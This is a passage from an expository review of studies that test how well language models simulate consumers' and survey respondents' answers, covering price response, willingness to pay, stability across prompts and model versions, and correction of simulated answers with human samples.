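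The purchase shares simulated with GPT-4o mini differed from the human ones by an average of 53 percentage points. This is worse than predicting 50 percent for every product and price, which can never be wrong by more than 50 points. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of how large the error would be with today's models.

### Three remedies and their costs

Adding missing demographic facts about the shopper to the prompt improved the demand curves but did not fully correct them. For Coca-Cola, Gui and Toubia also stated a fixed price for a competing product in the prompt. The simulated shoppers then bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never bought it when it cost more. Mentioning the competitor's price made it decisive, although many real shoppers don't check it.

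The researchers also increased the number of facts about each person from 14 to 30 by adding items such as financial literacy and personality. The error fell at first and then rose, so more detail can make the simulation less realistic. The researchers suggest that the model gave too much weight to facts that shoppers would normally ignore, though the longer prompts may also have made it harder for the model to use the relevant ones.

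They prefer to fix this by telling the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt explains that the price is drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer sees only one price. This reduced the error of every GPT model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, with reductions ranging from 1 percent to more than 60 percent. GPT-4o mini's error fell from 53 to 40 points, which is still too large for setting a price.

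It is unclear how much of this improvement came from mentioning the random price, because the revised prompt made two other changes. It told the model to act as an expert in predicting customers' behavior instead of as a customer, and it gave the lowest and highest prices, with the regular price exactly halfway between them. A fairer test would introduce the three changes one at a time. Revealing the pricing experiment also has a drawback, because the model may then simply produce the falling demand curve that theory predicts.

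Fine-tuning on human answers helped far more. Gui and Toubia trained GPT-4o mini on three groups of products, such as food, and tested it on a fourth, such as household supplies. The error was 13.4 points with the original prompt and 11.3 points when the prompts in both training and testing described the experiment. When the training data also included Amazon purchase records, which omit decisions not to buy, the description reduced the error more, from 23.3 points to 12.0 points.

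Fine-tuning required a human survey with nearly 40,000 answers. A company with that many answers could also average the human demand curves for its other products to predict demand for the new one. Fine-tuning is only worthwhile if it predicts demand more accurately than that average.

### Checking for changed assumptions without human data

In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, extend the objection to simulated experiments in general. To detect the problem, they ask simulated people about things the experiment could not have changed. If more of the lunch-box personas say they live in a city when the price is $30 than when it is $18, the two prices have produced different groups of people.

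The experiments used six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B. In one experiment, simulated people read a leading statement before a political question. In two others, an assistant praised or criticized a book or film, and the simulated people said how likely they were to read or watch it. Their traits, such as race, citizenship and party, often differed between the two versions of an experiment, even though both started with the same personas. Small samples produce some difference by chance, so a company should compare the result with the difference between two runs of the same version.

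Adding facts to the personas often reduced the differences, but the choice of facts mattered. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status increased the differences for several models. Adding questions closely related to the experiment then reduced them. Companies usually build personas from demographic facts, so a detailed customer profile may not reduce the differences.

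Lin and colleagues did not compare the corrected effects with effects measured in people. Their check can show that a simulated price experiment is unreliable, but an experiment that passes may still predict demand inaccurately.

### A comparison with sales

Nearly all of the human data so far come from people imagining a purchase, but *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (Huang and Wang, 2026) used actual online sales of 100 pairs of H&M trousers from 2018 and 2019. GPT-5-mini received a picture and description of the trousers, one of 50 customer profiles and a list of prices, and returned the probability of buying at each price. Listing the prices together should reduce the problem that Gui and Toubia describe, because it makes clear that the product stays the same.

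The raw purchase probabilities were far too high. In the published example, a simulated frequent H&M customer had a 95 percent chance of buying one pair of jeans at $11.99 and a 64 percent chance at $19.99. The researchers therefore used sales of 60 products to estimate how many customers saw each product, how common each customer profile was and how many people would never buy. They then predicted daily sales of the other 40 products.

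The average error was 1.44 items per day, the same as for a model that used numerical summaries of the pictures and text instead of GPT's probabilities. A further adjustment that stretched or shrank the probabilities reduced the error to 1.38. GPT-5-mini's answers thus contained some useful information about sales, but improved the forecasts by only about 4 percent.

Even this does not directly test price response. H&M chose the prices, and it may have cut them when trousers were selling badly or going out of season. A model can predict sales at those prices and still fail to predict the effect of changing only the price. To measure that effect, a company needs an experiment that sets prices at random.

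### Choosing between lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), the life-story comparison mentioned earlier, tests much larger trade-offs than those in a grocery purchase. The researchers randomly varied income, age at death and other facts in pairs of life stories, and GPT-5.4 and 2,907 Americans chose between the same pairs.

Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person 66 percent of the time when it answered immediately and 68 percent when it reasoned first. The model's advantage arose partly because people are inconsistent. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, their two choices had a correlation of only 0.49. The researchers assume that people sometimes answer at random and otherwise follow a fixed preference:

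correlation between repeated choices = (1 − share of random answers)²

This gives a random share of about 30 percent for people and 6 to 9 percent for GPT-5.4. After removing this noise, the researchers estimate that, on average, 80 percent of people prefer the same life in a pair. A model that always picked the more popular life would have a correlation of about 0.38 with individual choices. GPT-5.4 reached 0.33 without reasoning and 0.36 with it. Giving it the person's age, family and attitudes did not meaningfully help.

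The trade-offs are closer to WTP. Abdel Haq and colleagues divided the effect of each fact by the effect of income, much as Brand and colleagues divided by the effect of price. According to their coefficients, a longer life was worth about 45 percent more in GPT-5.4's answers without reasoning than in people's answers, and avoiding hardship at work was worth about 31 percent less. These differences were within the margin of error. With reasoning, the two were worth about 127 and 75 percent more than in people's answers. Reasoning therefore moved the model's trade-offs further from people's, although it improved its predictions of their choices.

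This is some of the best evidence that a recent model can recover human trade-offs without seeing the survey results. However, without reasoning, GPT-5.4 was influenced by which story came first about five times as strongly as people were, and in the opposite direction. Presenting the stories in random order keeps this order effect from distorting the average trade-offs, but the effect could distort results for a company that always lists its own product first.

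### Political conjoint studies

In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published conjoint studies on political questions, such as which immigrants to admit or which climate agreement to support. They used five models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and deliberately left out more advanced ones. They gave each simulated person the demographics of a real participant.

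Every model passed the test of whether people and models chose each feature about equally often. This test is too easy, because the original researchers had assigned the features at random. If people chose the option with a certain feature 70 percent of the time, choosing by coin toss would give 50 percent and a distance of about 0.15, well below the limit of 0.3.

A more informative measure is the size of each feature's effect, which is the average change in the probability of choosing an option when that feature changes. The models usually got the direction right for around 70 percent of the features or more. But their typical error was often above 5 percentage points, which is as large as the median effect in highly cited studies of this kind. The results for subgroups were less accurate, and no model passed the test for individuals.

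These studies didn't involve consumer products, but their results follow the same pattern as those for toothpaste and laptops. Simulated conjoint studies can often show whether people like a feature, but are much less reliable for measuring how much they like it.

### Choosing a heating system

*Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025) studied a purchase people rarely make. In a British survey, 561 people chose between heating systems, levels of insulation work and ownership plans, answering six questions on each topic. The models predicted which of three options each person chose in the sixth question.

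| Information about the person | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic property facts only | 42% | 41% | 37% | 47% |
| Demographics added | 41% | 40% | 39% | 47% |
| Five earlier choices added | 48% | 50% | 50% | 77% |
| Choices, demographics and attitudes added | 38% | 44% | 47% | 72% |

A mixed logit, a conventional choice model, predicted people's choices correctly 60 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did better when it was given the person's earlier choices, while demographics barely helped. But someone who has chosen a heat pump five times will probably choose one again, so simply predicting each person's most common choice might also do well. Details of the mixed logit are unpublished, so it is hard to tell whether it had the same information as DeepSeek-R1.

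The models chose gas boilers and "no insulation work" less often than people did. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learned in training to give socially desirable answers. In simulated demand, this bias would make a greener but more expensive product look more popular than it is. Adding earlier choices brought DeepSeek-R1's overall shares much closer to the human ones, though they still differed significantly.

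Other researchers use what customers have written in place of survey answers. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) built digital twins of Reddit users from their posts and report that the twins predicted the users' preferences with 87.73 percent accuracy. They also ran a conjoint study of computer monitors on the twins and describe the results as consistent with the market. Consistency with the market is a much looser test than comparison with a human study of the same monitors, and people who discuss products on Reddit may be unusually well informed.

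### Why results differ between products

Familiarity probably explains some of the differences. The internet contains a lot of discussion of laptop memory and hardly any of pancake-flavored toothpaste, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did much better on memory. Brand and colleagues noticed that the model seemed to overstate willingness to try new products, which would be a serious problem for a company testing an innovation. But familiarity can't explain all the differences, since the model also overestimated the value of fluoride, a familiar ingredient.

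For familiar products, the model may also repeat the usual price instead of estimating WTP. When Brand and colleagues asked GPT for the most it would pay for a particular Surface laptop, the median answer was $1,000, close to the market price. But some people would pay more than the market price, and many wouldn't buy the laptop at that price. The researchers therefore concentrated on WTP for features, which rarely have their own price.

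A model's accuracy also depends on how much people agree. About 80 percent of people shared the popular choice on the life stories, so GPT-5.4 could do well by finding that choice. This approach would fail for two laptop brands if half the market wanted each. Choices that involve waiting may be even harder to predict. Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not reproduce people's patience when choosing between money now and more money later, according to INFORMS's *New Research Provides Insights on How Generative AI Can Mimic Human Responses* (2024). Decisions about mortgages and insurance resemble these choices more than grocery purchases do.

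These explanations are tentative because the studies used different models, prompts and scores. To test the effect of familiarity properly, researchers would need to ask one model about matched familiar and unfamiliar products and survey people about the same products.

### Memorized results

Memorization could distort any comparison with published data. A model trained on the published willingness to pay for fluoride could reproduce that figure and still misestimate willingness to pay for a product that nobody has studied.

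However, a model trained on text about a study's results may still not match them closely. The political studies that Hung and colleagues repeated were widely cited, so the models had probably been trained on text about them, but the models still got the size of many effects wrong. Hung and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper limit on how well these models would do on new studies. That is reasonable for the models they tested, but newer models could do better.

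The best way to rule out copying is to use human data that the model can't have seen. The first toothpaste study met this condition because the human results appeared after the model's training data ended. Abdel Haq and colleagues collected GPT-5.4's choices before publishing their human results, and the heating data were unpublished, like the noodle data described earlier. A model tested on such data can still use what it has learned about similar products, which is the ability a company wants to test.

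This protection ends when researchers publish the data, because later models may train on them. A company's own unpublished surveys and price experiments are therefore especially useful for testing a new model, as long as the model hasn't trained on them.

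## How results change between runs, versions and model families

A company that finds a close match between a model's answers and its own unpublished surveys still needs to know whether the match holds when it repeats the test. The easiest test is to send the same prompt to the same model again. Rewording the prompt is a harder test, and switching to a new version or another model family is usually harder still. A result that holds through all of these changes depends less on the researcher's arbitrary choices, but it can still be wrong about consumers.

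### The same prompt again

If answers barely change when a researcher sends the same prompt twice, random word sampling has little effect on them. Not every study checks how much answers vary between runs. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), for example, uses only one answer per person and question.

*Plausible but Not Valid*, an August 2026 audit of 37 models, measured this on a large scale. The two researchers who later audited decision models ran it, simulating 100 employees from the same Lithuanian survey. To test repeatability, they had most of the models answer 20 times for each of 30 employees.

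They scored repeatability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between personas. It ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the 30 models with published figures, 22 were at least as repeatable as people, who scored 0.78 in earlier research. The comparison slightly favors the models, because people can change their minds between two surveys, while a model starts afresh each time.

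Simulated respondents can be too consistent or too unstable to represent people, so *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares how often simulated and real respondents change their answers when asked the same question again. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* found that common ways of adding variety to Qwen's answers, such as a higher temperature or an invented life story, cut reliability over ten days to 33–59 percent of the human level.

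### Consistent answers about the wrong people

Reliability has a precise meaning in classical test theory, which treats each answer as a true score plus random error:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed answers

*Answering the persona, not the person* points out that researchers implicitly apply this way of thinking to simulated respondents too. But a simulated respondent's "true score" is only the model's average answer for a persona, and it may not resemble the real person's true score.

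One question in the audit shows that models can answer consistently but inaccurately. Employees rated the statement "I don't like changes" from 1 to 5. Across 31 models, repeated answers for one persona had an average standard deviation of 0.21 points, while the personas' average answers had a standard deviation of 0.55. Differences between personas therefore made up about 87 percent of the variation, which would normally suggest a good measurement. But the simulated answers had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the same employees' real answers.

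Most of the models based their answers on how relevant the employee considered recent changes at work. This perceived relevance had a correlation of −0.72 with the simulated answers, but only −0.14 with the real ones. A model that exaggerates how much people dislike changes they consider irrelevant will do so in every run.

The simulated answers also varied too little. The median SD ratio was 0.55 on the questions about work performance and 0.47 on those about engagement with work. Despite this, the usual measure of a questionnaire's quality made the simulated data look better than the human data. This measure, Cronbach's alpha, shows how closely a person's answers to related questions agree. For k questions, it is:

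alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × [1 − (sum of the variances of the questions ÷ variance of the total score)]

The simulated alpha was higher than the human one in 79 percent of the comparisons, with a median difference of 0.05. The audit attributes this to the low variation in the answers, but low variation alone can't explain it. If every answer moved halfway toward the average, all the variances in the formula would fall to a quarter of their size and alpha would stay the same. Alpha rises only when the answers to different questions become more strongly correlated. With five questions of equal variance, for example, raising the average correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 raises alpha from 0.77 to 0.88.

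The models' answers were too consistent across related scales, such as energy at work and absorption in work. In the human data, a third of the pairs of these scales were too similar to count as separate, compared with about two-thirds in the simulated data. A company that simulates only consistent customers would miss customers who love the look of a lunch box but hate its lid.

The audit also gives each model an overall score from 0 to 1. The score combines the distribution of answers, the correlations between questions, alpha, differences between groups, and the indirect effect of attitudes to change on performance through engagement. The real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89, and the best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula fitted only to other employees' answers scored 0.82.

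GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the most repeatable of the 37 models but scored only 0.61 and 0.59, and Sonnet ranked last. This is the clearest case so far of high reliability without validity, although the survey covers attitudes to work rather than purchases.

### Reworded prompts

Rewording a prompt tests whether a result depends on one particular phrasing, though the result need not stay exactly the same, because wording affects people's answers too. In the audit, translating the questionnaire from Lithuanian into English changed the average answer to a question by 0.26 points. Two runs of the same prompt differed by only 0.05 points, so repeating the prompt alone would have made the answers look more stable than they were.

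*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studied how prompts affect willingness to pay (WTP) for hotel rooms. Three models chose between 240 pairs of rooms in Hong Kong that differed in price, view, floor and other features. The researchers estimated WTP from these choices, much as Brand and colleagues did for toothpaste. They then swapped the order of the two rooms in every pair and repeated the test. The table gives the results for both orders in Hong Kong dollars per night (HK$100 is about $13), along with estimates from an earlier study of hotel guests.

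| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view instead of city view | 511, 193 | 116, 365 | 264, 241 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874, 1,529 | 1,349, 1,473 | 849, 725 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616, 1,234 | 712, 747 | 439, 403 | 122 |
| Use of a smartphone | 1,287, 1,259 | 377, 378 | 128, 190 | 164 |

Llama's willingness to pay (WTP) for free cancellation was more than three times Gemini's, regardless of the order of the rooms. For the view, room order affected WTP as much as the choice of model did. Swapping the rooms tripled GPT-4o's WTP and cut Llama's by more than half.

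Three rewordings of the prompt hardly changed Gemini's results, but Llama's varied so much that some became negative. Temperature mattered less, since combining ten runs at a temperature of 0.7 gave similar estimates to single runs at 0.

Longer descriptions raised WTP considerably. The original prompt mentioned that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails. Without these details, WTP for club access fell by about half in all three models. Reusens and colleagues treat this as a framing effect and warn that hotels could exploit it. But part of the drop is reasonable, because a guest who doesn't know about the breakfast should pay less for the club. The researchers' other example is more convincing evidence of a framing effect. Adding praise for the sunsets and for famous people's boats in the harbor roughly doubled Gemini's WTP for the view and more than quadrupled that of the other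 two models.

Companies often use A/B tests to compare two versions of a product or an advertisement. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports that simulated answers shift systematically between prompts with the same meaning, and proposes a statistical test designed to be stable across wordings. A simple precaution is to use about ten wordings and see whether the leakproof lid wins under nearly all of them, because even ten thousand answers to a single wording can't show whether the result depends on that wording.

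### A model's own choices

The travel study's prompt told the model that it was an assistant making decisions for a user, so the results don't show how well models predict hotel guests' choices. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only as a reference point. A model could correctly predict that guests would pay HK$771 for a harbor view and still decide that a user is better off saving the money. To measure prediction, researchers have to ask the model what the described guest would choose.

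Telling the models more about the user made the results harder to interpret. When the prompt described a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini always picked the cheaper room, so its choices revealed no WTP for anything else. When the prompt described a business traveler who wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible and whose company paid for everything, Gemini's choices implied a WTP of HK$92,562 a night for club access.

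That figure is enormous because the prompt had given Gemini a good reason to ignore the price, so the WTP formula divided by a number close to zero. Both prompts in effect told the model which room to choose, so the results are weak evidence of how real students and business travelers weigh price against comfort.

### New versions of a model

If a result held across versions of a model, that would show it doesn't depend on the details of one round of training. Companies need to check this even if they never choose to switch models, because developers retire old models and may change a model without renaming it. According to *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), Bisbee and colleagues found that the same prompt could produce quite different distributions of answers over time. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė add that such changes may come unannounced and aren't always improvements. They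 also note that most studies report only one version of each model.

In the toothpaste studies, switching to a newer GPT model moved the simulated WTP for fluoride further from the human figure. The 37-model audit found a more worrying change, which a company checking only the overall score would have missed. MiniMax M2.7 and its successor M3 had almost the same overall score, 0.809 and 0.814. The researchers also fitted a regression to each model's simulated answers and used it to predict the real employees' performance at work from their attitudes and engagement. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. The regression fitted to M2.7's answers had an R² of 0.28, the same as one fitted to real people's answers, while the regression fitted to M3's answers had an R² of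 −0.24.

The audit concludes that newer versions are not consistently better. Its examples are Claude Opus, which fell from 0.79 to 0.74 between versions 4.7 and 4.8, and GLM, which fell from 0.71 to 0.64 between 5.1 and 5.2. Neither example is strong. Opus 4.7's score varied by 0.12 across six runs with 30 employees. Runs with 100 employees should vary less, but Opus's drop of 0.05 could still be chance. The two GLM versions did equally well on distributions, correlations and alpha, and GLM 5.2 lost most of its points because it greatly exaggerated the indirect effect. The conclusion is still reasonable, because the MiniMax results show that a new version can be much worse for a particular purpose.

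A company can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of prompts with known human answers and rerunning them whenever the model changes. The review *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) also recommends comparing versions under fixed prompts. This requires knowing which version produced each answer. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports that its records lack this information for some answers, and that part of it was compiled only after the data had been collected.

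### Family, generation and size

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025, since revised) compared the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. It tested a large model, a smaller one and an older one from each family, such as Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2. Each of the 12 models answered each of 16 questions from classic psychology experiments 100 times, at a temperature of 0.5. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability.

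The researchers counted an answer as rational if it followed expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, and used probabilities correctly. They counted it as human-like if it was irrational in the same way as the most common human answer. They put all other answers in a third category.

One question has two versions. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure gain of $500 and a 50 percent chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the sure option leaves the person with $1,500, and the gamble gives an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure gain in the first version and gamble in the second, so the researchers counted this pair of choices as human-like. They counted taking the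 sure option both times as rational.

These definitions have two weaknesses. Someone who likes risk could gamble both times without violating expected utility theory, but the study puts that pair of choices in the third category. And because "human-like" means the majority's answer, a model that gives that answer all 100 times gets a perfect score even if many people answer differently. The study therefore measures whether a model shares typical human biases, but not whether it reproduces the variation in people's answers.

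Newer and larger models generally gave more human-like answers about preferences and more rational answers about beliefs. Of these trends, only the one between larger size and more human-like preferences was not statistically significant. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

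More rational beliefs are a drawback for consumer research if shoppers don't share them. A better model might correctly calculate that a family pack costs more per kilogram than two small ones, while many customers buy the family pack anyway. The simulated Europeans had the same problem, since they almost never got a compound-interest question wrong.

Results also differed between model families. Averaged over each family's three models, Gemini's answers about preferences were 22.9 percentage points less likely to be rational than GPT's and 16.7 points more likely to be human-like. Llama's answers about beliefs were 25 points less likely to be rational than GPT's and 21 points more likely to be human-like. But there were only six preference questions, so a different result on one or two of them could produce a gap as large as Gemini's.

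Bini and colleagues' baseline prompts asked the models for their own decisions. When the prompts instead told the models to think of themselves as real-world retail investors, the share of rational answers to preference questions fell by only 3.9 points, and answers about beliefs did not change significantly. In these experiments, the choice of model family could therefore matter much more than an instruction to answer as a person would.

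All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures for particular families are out of date. Bini and colleagues also separate model size from generation imperfectly. For example, they treat GPT-4o as the small counterpart of GPT-4, although OpenAI released GPT-4o more than a year after GPT-4.

Models in the same family may also behave so differently that testing one doesn't show how the others behave. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for political and social views without giving them personas. On party preference, the total variation distance from the human distribution ranged from 0.27 to 0.72 among seven Qwen3 models, and all four models from other families fell within that range. The Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters was the best of the seven on party preference and the one with 14 billion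 was the worst, but on immigration the larger model did worse (0.48 against 0.33).

### Dividing up the variation

A researcher can find out which of these changes matters most by varying them all in one experiment and estimating each one's share of the total variance. Psychologists call this approach generalizability theory.

In an invented example, two model families, with two versions each, estimate the most that two personas would pay for the lunch box. The researcher uses two wordings of the prompt and draws two answers each time. This produces 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 prices, with an average of $20. Suppose each source of variation simply moves the price up or down by a fixed amount:

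| Source | Effect on the price | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | $5 up or down | 25 | 62.5% |
| Family | $3 up or down | 9 | 22.5% |
| Prompt | $2 up or down | 4 | 10% |
| Version | $1 up or down | 1 | 2.5% |
| Draw | $1 up or down | 1 | 2.5% |
| Total | | 40 | 100% |

To calculate the share of variance for family, the researcher averages the 16 prices from each family, which gives $23 and $17. Both are $3 from the overall average of $20, so the variance is 3² = 9, or 22.5 percent of the total variance of 40. The calculation for personas, prompts and draws works the same way. For versions, the researcher measures how far each version's average is from its own family's average.

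Collecting more answers reduces only the error from the smallest source. A company that uses one family, one version and one prompt will typically get an average about $3.74 away from $20 (the square root of 9 + 1 + 4), however many answers it collects. The $20 is only an average over these models, and real people might pay $15.

The company wants answers to vary between personas, but those differences can be unrealistic even when personas account for a large share of the variation. In the audit's question about disliking change, the persona's share was large, but the simulated differences were almost unrelated to the real ones.

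In real data, a wording may also raise prices in one family and lower them in another, as swapping the hotel rooms did for the price of the view, so combinations of wording and family need their own share of the variation. Two families are too few to estimate how much families differ in general.

### When models agree

If GPT, Gemini and Llama all predict that customers prefer the leakproof lid, the result doesn't depend on one developer's methods. It can still be wrong, because developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so the three predictions don't independently confirm one another.

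*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) gives two cases in which a company would have been badly wrong to treat agreement between models as confirmation. Gemini and the Korean model EXAONE answered questions about media use as the same simulated Koreans. In a 2024 survey, 13.7 percent of real people used generative AI, but Gemini's figure was 26.2 percentage points too high and EXAONE's was 23.4 points too high. The paper suggests that the models may reflect habits from after the survey, since real use had risen to 31.6 percent by 2025. On the 2025 questions, 86.5 percent of real people used short-form content, but the models' figures were too low by 69.4 and 54.5 points.

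Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that models shared a similar error about emotions. European Americans said they expressed emotions such as pride more strongly than emotions that bring people together, such as friendly feelings. All six models answering as European Americans gave the opposite result. All three models in the hotel study also gave club access a higher value than a harbor view, while guests valued the view more. However, the study had not asked the models to predict guests' choices.

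The 37-model audit measured agreement between models by scoring one model against another's answers instead of the human data. The average score was 0.73, about the same as the median model's score against people, 0.71. These two figures are weak evidence of shared errors, because models that all made the same mistakes should agree with one another much more than with people. The researchers nevertheless describe the models as too alike. Models from the same developer were only slightly more alike, at 0.77. The question about disliking change is better evidence of shared errors, because 29 of the 31 models relied heavily on the same fact in the persona.

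### Averaging several models

Averaging predictions from several models removes errors that differ between them but keeps the errors they share. It can also remove differences between respondents. Suppose two models estimate what four personas would pay for the lunch box:

| | Persona 1 | Persona 2 | Persona 3 | Persona 4 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $16 | $24 | $20 | $28 | $4.47 |
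| Model B | $24 | $16 | $28 | $20 | $4.47 |
| Average | $20 | $20 | $24 | $24 | $2.00 |

The overall average stays at $22, but the spread falls by more than half. A company would not learn that some customers would pay only $16 and others would pay $28.

When the audit averaged all 37 models' answers for each persona, the overall score was 0.56, lower than any single model's. Much of this drop came from the indirect effect, on which the averaged answers scored zero. The averaged answers also matched the distribution of people's answers less closely than 36 of the 37 models did.

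Averaging reduces the spread, which doesn't matter to a company that wants only total demand. A company that needs the spread can pool the models' answers instead, which keeps all eight prices in the example separate and preserves the standard deviation of $4.47. But if one model's prices are generally higher than the other's, pooling adds that difference to the spread, even though it has nothing to do with customers. Showing each model's results separately is usually more informative.

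### Choosing a favorable model

When results vary this much, researchers can find a model that supports almost any conclusion, sometimes without meaning to. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) calls this freedom of choice a critical threat to research with simulated samples. It suggests that differences in researchers' choices may help explain why studies disagree about how well simulations work.

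Chance alone can make one model look good. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy score of 0.70, and random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 affect each measured score. The highest measured score will be about 0.78 on average. A company that picks the model with that score and reports it should still expect 0.70 on the next product.

How well a model does also depends on the choice of score, the task and the settings. MiniMax M3 came first in the audit, but it would have come 22nd of 37 if the researchers had counted only distributions, correlations and alpha. In the pay-what-you-want study, GPT-4o was the least accurate of three models for the exhibition and the most accurate for the concert. High reasoning effort raised the audit score for three of six models and lowered it for the other three. Describing personas in prose and leaving out two facts reordered the models, and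 the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.51 with the old one.

Leaving out models that fail can also make simulations look more dependable than they are. Reusens and colleagues tried four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but published no WTP estimates for them because they tended to pick whichever room came first or appeared to prefer higher prices. The paper discloses this, so readers can see that the models differed more than the table suggests. If a company left out such models without saying so, its results would be misleading.

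The best remedy is to choose and record the model, its exact version, the prompt, the settings and the score before seeing any results. The audit fixed its analysis plan, including the weights in the overall score, before collecting any simulated answers. It also published the rankings under other weights, so readers can see how much the order depends on the weights chosen.

If a company has no good reason to prefer one model in advance, it can use part of its human data to choose one and the rest to test it, so that the final score comes from answers that weren't used to choose the model. The company should also report results from at least two or three other model families under the same prompt, including any that failed. If the leakproof lid wins with Claude and loses with Gemini, the company needs to ask customers.

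Recording which model version was used doesn't guarantee that anyone can run it again. During the audit, four models became unavailable before the researchers could test the prose personas on them. A company can keep its own copy of an open-weight model and repeat the test years later. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the company should at least save every prompt and answer along with the date.

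## Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

A company that has both human and simulated answers can test the model against the human answers and, if it passes, use it in place of people in later studies. The company can also survey some people in every study and use their answers to correct the simulated ones. Hullman and colleagues argue that firm conclusions about human behavior require this correction.

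### Why passing a test is not enough

Hullman and colleagues use the term "validate-then-simulate" for testing a model and then relying on it. One of their examples is the study by Brand and colleagues, who took realistic demand curves as a sign that GPT could stand in for consumers.

Their objection rests on a result in econometrics. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, showed when a researcher can safely replace human answers with a model's. The model must not have trained on the material in the study, and its errors must be unrelated to whatever the study examines. Unless the model reproduces the human answers exactly, there can always be some analysis that it gets wrong, even if its errors are small.

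Suppose half of a company's customers are parents, who would pay $22 for the lunch box on average, while the others would pay $20. The model predicts $23 for parents and $19 for the others. Its overall average of $21 is right, and each group's prediction is off by only a dollar. But the simulated difference between the groups is $4, when the real one is $2. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labeled 90 percent of cases correctly. A regression on those labels was still off by roughly 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

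An earlier study can't rule this out, because the model's errors may be unrelated to parenthood for lunch boxes but strongly related to it for school bags. To find out, the company would have to collect human answers about school bags, which it had hoped to avoid.

Hullman and colleagues do accept one kind of generalization, which they credit to Manning and Horton. If the company lists all 400 of its products, picks 40 at random and asks people about those, the model's average error on the 40 is a fair estimate of its error on the whole list. This holds even if the model has memorized some of the answers. But the company can't tell from a typical error of $2 which prices are too high and which are too low.

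### The case for replacing people anyway

The main reasons to replace human respondents with simulated ones are money and time. According to *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, a guide to software for combining human and simulated answers, a survey response might cost several dollars, while a prediction often costs less than a cent. At $3 per person, testing 200 lid designs on 50 people each would cost $30,000. Simulating the same number of answers at one cent each would cost $100. Stanford University (2025) quotes the researcher Jacy Anthis, who calls research on people "time-consuming, expensive, and hard to replicate".

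No company would pay $30,000 for a study to compare early sketches of a lid. A company could run a small human pilot instead, but with few participants, a significant result is more likely to be a fluke. A model can answer enough times to make sampling error very small.

Hullman and colleagues accept much of this for early research, as long as the company then tests the most promising designs on people. They doubt that the screening will be very precise, because most ideas have little or no effect, and even a slight bias in the model can move useless ideas up the list. In four experiments by Manning and colleagues, simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects. The two they got wrong were among the smaller effects, and a new lid probably has a small effect too.

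### The basic estimator

Suppose the company wants to know its customers' average WTP for the lunch box. It surveys 100 customers chosen at random. It also prompts the model to answer as each of those 100 customers and as each of 5,000 others chosen at random, using a persona based on the customer's real profile.

| | Average human answer | Average simulated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 surveyed customers | $22.50 | $20.60 |
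| 5,000 other customers | unknown | $20.00 |

The surveyed customers show how far off the model is, and the company adds that gap to the large simulated sample:

corrected average = average simulated answer over many cases + average of (human answer − simulated answer) over the cases with both

For the lunch box, the corrected estimate is $20.00 + ($22.50 − $20.60) = $21.90, which is 60 cents less than the estimate from the human answers alone. The model predicts 60 cents more for the surveyed customers than for the others, which suggests that the survey happened to reach slightly too many people willing to pay a high price.

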